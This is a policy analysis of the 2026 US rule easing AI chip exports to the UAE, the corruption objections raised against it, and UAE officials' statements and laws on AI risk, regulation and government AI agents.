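BIS took the UAE off its lists of concern for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons. It also moved the country to Group A:5, which Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* points out is the same favoured category as longstanding NATO allies. Under BIS's current enforcement policy, this move alone would have let almost any buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. BIS therefore kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only the buyers it had approved. Some of these buyers also gained access to Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing exemption for certain military and dual-use (both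 civilian and military) goods.

| Buyer | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No expiry date |
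| MGX | Licence needed | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | Licence needed | No | May apply to join the list |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, when their approval expires, or apply to keep it. The rule does not define the phrase, which could mean moving a headquarters to the United States or selling control to Americans. Such a sale is hard to imagine while Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42.

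*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes eligibility under the new regime as "conditional", and press coverage that called the regime "licence-free" overstated the change. Both the final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. Separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, exporters must keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. The commerce secretary must decide on a company's application to join the list within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

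But approved buyers face no limit on quantity, as The Edge Singapore reported. This is the biggest change from the 2025 licences, under which G42 had to request each batch and officials could refuse the next one. The rule also adds no new checks on customers who rent computing time from an approved company. BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

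The Federal Register text justifies the change mainly by the UAE's value as a partner, citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the 2026 American campaign Operation Epic Fury, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praises the UAE's own export controls. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision.

### The objections

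Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt". She objected to it on security grounds and because of the Trump family's business.

Warren's August letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, cites a Politico report that unnamed government staff had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead. In February, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had told Congress that the administration had done "very thorough due diligence". He said the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to deal with concerns about its links to China, according to a report carried by MEXC, a crypto exchange. If the steps are verifiable, publishing the evidence for them would help the administration's case.

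The business argument concerns World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Aryam Investment, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, bought 49% of it for about half a billion dollars. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the purchase took place four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and became public only a year later. After the purchase, Witkoff pushed for the UAE chip agreement. Warren put Trump's own gain at $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

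MGX brought World Liberty further business by paying for its $2 billion investment in Binance in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, according to Benzinga's *Elizabeth Warren Calls UAE Chip Export Rule 'Corrupt'* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds the dollars in the meantime and can earn interest on them. World Liberty's benefit was this interest, which at a rate of 4% would be about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. BeInCrypto describes the $2 billion as an investment in World Liberty, which seems to be a mistake, since Binance received the tokens.

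World Liberty has denied any connection between the share sale and chip policy, and Trump has said his sons handle the business. Whatever anyone intended, the payments create a serious conflict of interest, because the president's family was earning money from a man whose companies needed the administration's approval to buy chips. The payments do not prove that the money secured the chips. By July 2026 the US also had an ally under Iranian fire and a stalled investment programme to revive. Just Security gives those as the likely motives and adds that the family's financial ties "may also have helped", which seems a fair reading of what is public so far.

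### Nvidia and the threat of a tax

The supply of chips became less certain again in November 2026, when Hancock reported that Jensen Huang, who had built personal relationships with Gulf leaders, had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told her that the existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully where its chips end up.

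News that Nvidia processors had reached China despite the ban gave Congress another reason to act. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) does not connect those chips to the UAE.

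On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres abroad. He said China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. Such a tax would seem inconsistent with the July rule, which encourages eight American companies to bring chips to the UAE. It might also not apply to Stargate UAE, because G42 is building it, with the American companies as partners and customers. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an advantage. They would gain this advantage only if they could still get the chips.

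Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Warren is therefore in line to take over the Senate committee that oversees export controls, about three months before G42's exemption expires.

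## What UAE leaders say about AI risk, and the rules they have made, 2023 to 2026

Al Olama has spoken publicly about the risks of AI since at least 2023, when he warned of a "big catastrophe". In 2026 he called fears of doom exaggerated.

### Fear of acting too late

On 11 October 2023 Al Olama told a conference in Dubai that his biggest fear was slow government. Waiting 20 years to govern AI would be "too late", he said, because people who were ahead of the regulators could cause widespread damage. But he also said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." He explained, as Cabral reported in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, that AI is not one tool. A self-driving car needs different rules from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, or a system that recognises images. He said governments should therefore write rules for each use of AI, industry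 by industry.

The next month, he told Al-Monitor (2023) that trying to regulate "everything that has the word AI in it" was "a non-starter". He said governments should neither hide from the technology nor ignore its effects.

On 28 November 2023, at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama compared overregulation to the Ottoman Empire's rejection of the printing press. In his account, reported in Hetzner (2023), *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake Qurans, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see what printing did to other societies first. He said the Middle East then went without the press for 200 years. The history is less certain than he suggested, since Jewish printers were already working in Istanbul before the supposed ban of 1515. His example is also a ban, the most extreme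 kind of regulation, which few people propose for AI.

In the same speech, he described a plan for workers that he called "reskill, retool, and retire". Some people would train for new jobs, others would get AI tools for their current jobs, and those too old to retrain could retire early.

In January 2024, AI minister Omar Al Olama told an audience in Davos that countries could not regulate AI separately and that officials needed to understand it before regulating it, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*.

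### Acceleration at home, "tyranny" at the UN

By April 2025 Al Olama was calling the UAE's approach "acceleration". He told officials and experts at the Dubai AI Retreat that the UAE had chosen this approach, while most debates set innovation against regulation. He also said the country should not "compromise regulation for the sake of innovation", according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. His choice of word is a fairly strong hint that the government would favour speed in the hard cases, where a rule would slow a product down.

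He was still warning of AI's dangers in December 2025, at the Milken Institute's summit in Abu Dhabi, according to The Circuit's *Milken conference wrestles with AI’s impact on Mideast, Africa* (2025). On 6 July 2026, at the United Nations dialogue where he stood in for the president, he said AI would become tyrannical unless it was accessible to "the many ... not just the few". He wanted AI infrastructure spread around the world and an independent judiciary, so that institutions like the UN could shape the technology's future, The National reported. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* interpreted the independent judiciary as judicial bodies that work across borders. It is unclear what such bodies would judge or which governments would accept their rulings.

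The state news agency's account of the address, published in Aletihad as *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), leaves out Al Olama's remarks about tyranny and judges. It reports that he asked governments to shift their focus from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and to concentrate less on individual AI models. He may well have said all of this, but asking for an international court is in tension with asking governments to focus less on regulation, because a court needs rules to apply.

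The warning about "the few" is also awkward coming from an Emirati minister, because a council of eleven people directs AI policy and investment in Abu Dhabi, and its investment company MGX owns parts of three leading AI developers. Al Olama was presumably thinking of concentration among countries. The UAE has a better case on that point, since a large data centre in Abu Dhabi spreads computing power beyond the United States and China.

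### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that people could better understand the risks of its new capabilities, Aletihad reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The next day Trump dismissed such calls as "negative", according to Aletihad.

The UAE's media gave the idea a mixed reception. Sky News Arabia found the timing suspicious and compared the AI companies to a drug maker that spends years selling investors a miracle cure, then announces just before release that the drug may be dangerous. In an editorial, *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026), The National said governments should "regulate risks" and keep humans in charge. Al Bayan's feature on the split in the industry cited 435 AI incidents and risks in a single month. In *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses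 need*, Wade (2026) argued for a pause on commercial grounds, saying that most companies are nowhere close to exhausting what today's technology can do.

Officials were less divided. On 6 October, the day the AIATC met, council member and presidential adviser Faisal Al Bannai opened an AI fair in Abu Dhabi by dismissing talk of a slowdown as "bla, bla". He said everyone was going ahead at full steam, according to *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, Peljto's (2026) report for the Serbian newspaper Danas.

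Al Bannai had sounded less certain in May 2025. *Governments urged to keep up with new tech* (Cabral, 2025) reported that he called it "a big dilemma" whether to hold a technology back until there was high assurance it would work, though he already thought it "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on". He is also an interested party, because he is secretary general of the research council whose institute builds the UAE's Falcon AI models.

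Al Olama told CNBC on 8 October that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, according to a summary of the interview in Al Bayan. He said hindering innovation was entirely the wrong way to deal with AI. He described the country's attitude as cautious optimism and the global debate as dangerously pessimistic. Asked about recent leaks and security breaches at AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out scenarios of destruction.

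His most pointed remark was that the word "lab" makes AI companies sound like non-profit institutions working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He wanted the debate to move from whether the technology is dangerous to how to hold these companies accountable. MGX owns stakes in several of them, so it would share any cost of doing so.

Al Bannai's argument against slowing down depends on his prediction that nobody else will. If he is right, a pause by the UAE alone would achieve little, because other countries' companies train the most advanced models. But three people who run such companies had just said they favoured slowing down, so his prediction was less certain than he suggested. The UAE would also matter more to a joint slowdown than most countries of its size, because it invests in the leading developers and is building a gigawatt of computing power for American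 customers. This gives it some influence, but it also stands to lose a lot of money if the chips sit idle.

UAE officials had a reason to side with Trump, because his administration decides on their chip supply. They would probably have sided with him anyway, since Al Olama had made acceleration the national ethos 17 months earlier.

The disagreement did not harm relations with OpenAI. On 2 November Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that there was "no room for debate" over human control of AI, and called energy the industry's biggest challenge (Gnana, 2026, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*). The emirate signed its agreements with OpenAI that month.

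### Sheikh Tahnoon's side

The men who run the AI companies talk mainly about opportunity. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy. Al Olama told the same audience to expect disruption in the public and private sectors (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Sheikh Tahnoon's reported remarks to the AIATC that month were about research, investment and foreign partnerships.

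G42 and the institute that builds Falcon signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. G42 published its own framework in February 2025, with thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments are voluntary, so G42 would have to enforce them itself. The National (2025) reported that G42 has also co-hosted a conference on responsible AI with Microsoft and others.

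### How far Al Olama's statements agree

Most of what Al Olama has said since 2023 fits the view that governments should write rules early for particular uses of AI but should not ban or pause the technology itself. Someone who holds that view can fear a 20-year delay and still refuse to slow AI down.

His statements about the danger are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he described AI's power as "unlike anything we've seen before" and the dangers as too many to pinpoint. AI became far more capable over the next three years, yet he came to say that people exaggerated its capabilities. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, such as early fears that did not come true. But in May 2026 he had told more than 400 senior officials that AI agents brought "advanced capabilities for independent thinking, planning, and execution", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national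 retreat* (2026). He warned them that governments without agents risked a widening gap. He describes AI as more capable when promoting it to ministries than when an interviewer raises the risks.

### Rules for uses, rules for models

The case for regulating uses is stronger than the printing press story suggests. The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on what people use it for. The same language model can draft a restaurant menu or a prescription, and only the prescription needs a pharmacist to check it. Regulators of health, transport and banking already know the harms in their fields and can often measure them. A transport authority doesn't need to understand the software to require that self-driving taxis crash less often than human drivers, and it can keep the rule when the software changes. Rules for models become outdated faster. For example, a law that covers only models above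 a certain size will miss small ones as they improve.

The approach also suits a country that imports much of its AI. The UAE can decide what a hospital in Dubai may do with an American model, but it has much less say over how engineers in California train it.

But companies now sell one general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and ministries, and some of its risks fall outside all of those sectors. If a model can help someone write malware or design a pathogen, no health or transport regulator is responsible for preventing it. A flaw in the model can affect every customer at once, but each regulator sees only the damage in its own sector. Criminal law applies to the person who misuses the model, but usually after the attack. The developer is in the best position to test the model beforehand, but a government that regulates only how AI is used has no rule requiring the developer to do so.

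The European Union faced this problem when writing its AI Act. The first draft, from 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of the law still consists of rules for particular uses. Al Olama seems right about what such rules can do, but wrong to treat them as enough.

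His call to hold the labs accountable goes some way towards this, because it concerns developers. But he would need to say what they are accountable for. Without a duty to test, a company could legally release a dangerous model, and victims could act only after they were harmed and would have to prove who caused it.

He is clearest about limits on AI when it is used in war. On 14 October 2026 he urged the major powers to agree on regulating AI in weapons, according to *'Minimise catastrophes'* (Christou, 2026). In 2023 he had said that AI drones could work well in military operations but that a failure would be "a big issue". The demand fits his general view because weapons are a use of AI. It also affects the UAE little for now, since EDGE, the defence group that Al Bannai chairs, makes drones and can go on selling them until the major powers reach agreement.

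### The charter, the policy position and the law

The UAE's general statements about AI are not binding, and its binding laws mostly cover a particular activity or kind of data.

| Measure | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI charter, 2024 | No | Twelve principles for developing and using AI |
| International AI policy position, 2024 | No | What the UAE supports in talks with other countries |
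| Data protection law, 2021 | Yes, but without implementing regulations as of mid-2026 | Personal data, including data that AI systems process |
| Cybercrime law, 2021 | Yes | Hacking, online fraud and false information |
| Dubai's self-driving vehicle law, 2023 | Yes, in Dubai | Licences for operators and compensation for damage |
| Regulation 10 of Dubai's international financial centre, 2023 | Yes, in that free zone | Personal data that autonomous systems process |
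| Social media ban for under-15s, in place by July 2026 | Yes | Children's use of social media |

Al Olama's office published the charter in mid-2024. Its principles include safety, privacy, human oversight and avoiding bias. They are sensible and broad, and the charter itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

The Cabinet approved the international position that October. Al Olama's office wrote it with the foreign ministry, and parts of it seem inconsistent with his argument about uses. The UAE advocates "built-in checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments enforce ethical standards, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024). It also supports international rules that would hold countries accountable for building potentially harmful or destabilising AI tools. Both proposals apply to the technology and its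 makers, whatever the eventual use. The second would also apply to the UAE, which builds its own models.

In the CNBC interview, Al Olama said the UAE already had regulations that were proactive but not restrictive, a kind of legislation he called unique in the world. He said it kept AI from getting out of control or spreading misinformation. The cybercrime law does punish false information online, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but human rights groups object that its wording is broad enough to be used against critics of the government. There is less support for his claim about control. Dubai's vehicle law covers the control of cars, but no law in the table requires developers to show that people can stop or correct a general-purpose model.

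Dubai's AI Seal does not fill the gap either. Companies earn higher grades for their presence in the country and their contribution to it, so a firm with a large Dubai office could presumably earn a high grade even if it were careless about safety. A conference speaker quoted by Aletihad, however, described the seal as certifying compliance for models that companies develop or deploy locally.

In November 2023 the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have set up institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities. The UAE was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, formed a year after the declaration, and it is unclear whether any Emirati body now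 tests frontier models. The country would be well placed to ask for access to them, as a large customer of the companies that build them and a shareholder in them.

### Agents that have to earn trust

The government can apply its principles most directly to its own AI agents. On 14 October 2026, Al Olama said that AI must earn trust through accountability and oversight matched to the risk before it gets broader powers to make decisions, according to Ibrahim's *Omar Al Olama* (2026). Sky News Arabia reported that at about the same time he revealed the "control tower" that tracks the agents' decisions, and presented it as part of a balanced approach to expanding the use of agents while protecting individuals.

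The name suggests a central team that can see every agent and redirect one that goes wrong, as air traffic controllers do with aircraft. It is unclear whether the tower's staff can stop an agent or only watch it, whether they answer to someone other than the ministries they monitor, and whether the tower covers state companies. ADNOC, the state oil company, had more than 115 agents working in areas such as finance, procurement and auditing by May 2026, according to Dubai Protocol.

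Requiring agents to earn trust before they get more power is a good principle, but it conflicts with the government's April 2028 deadline for its 50% target. Some agents will fail or take longer than planned, and nobody can know in advance how many will be ready by then. A minister whose agent makes too many mistakes in testing will have to choose between the principle and the target.

The first four agents, launched on 20 May 2026, mostly help staff. They support procurement teams, find information for customer service workers, manage IT problems and check data in tax audits. The tax agent could probably do the most harm to an individual. A business that receives a wrong tax bill needs to know whether an agent helped produce it and which official can correct it. When the government launched the agent, it promised faster audits and better compliance but did not mention appeals.
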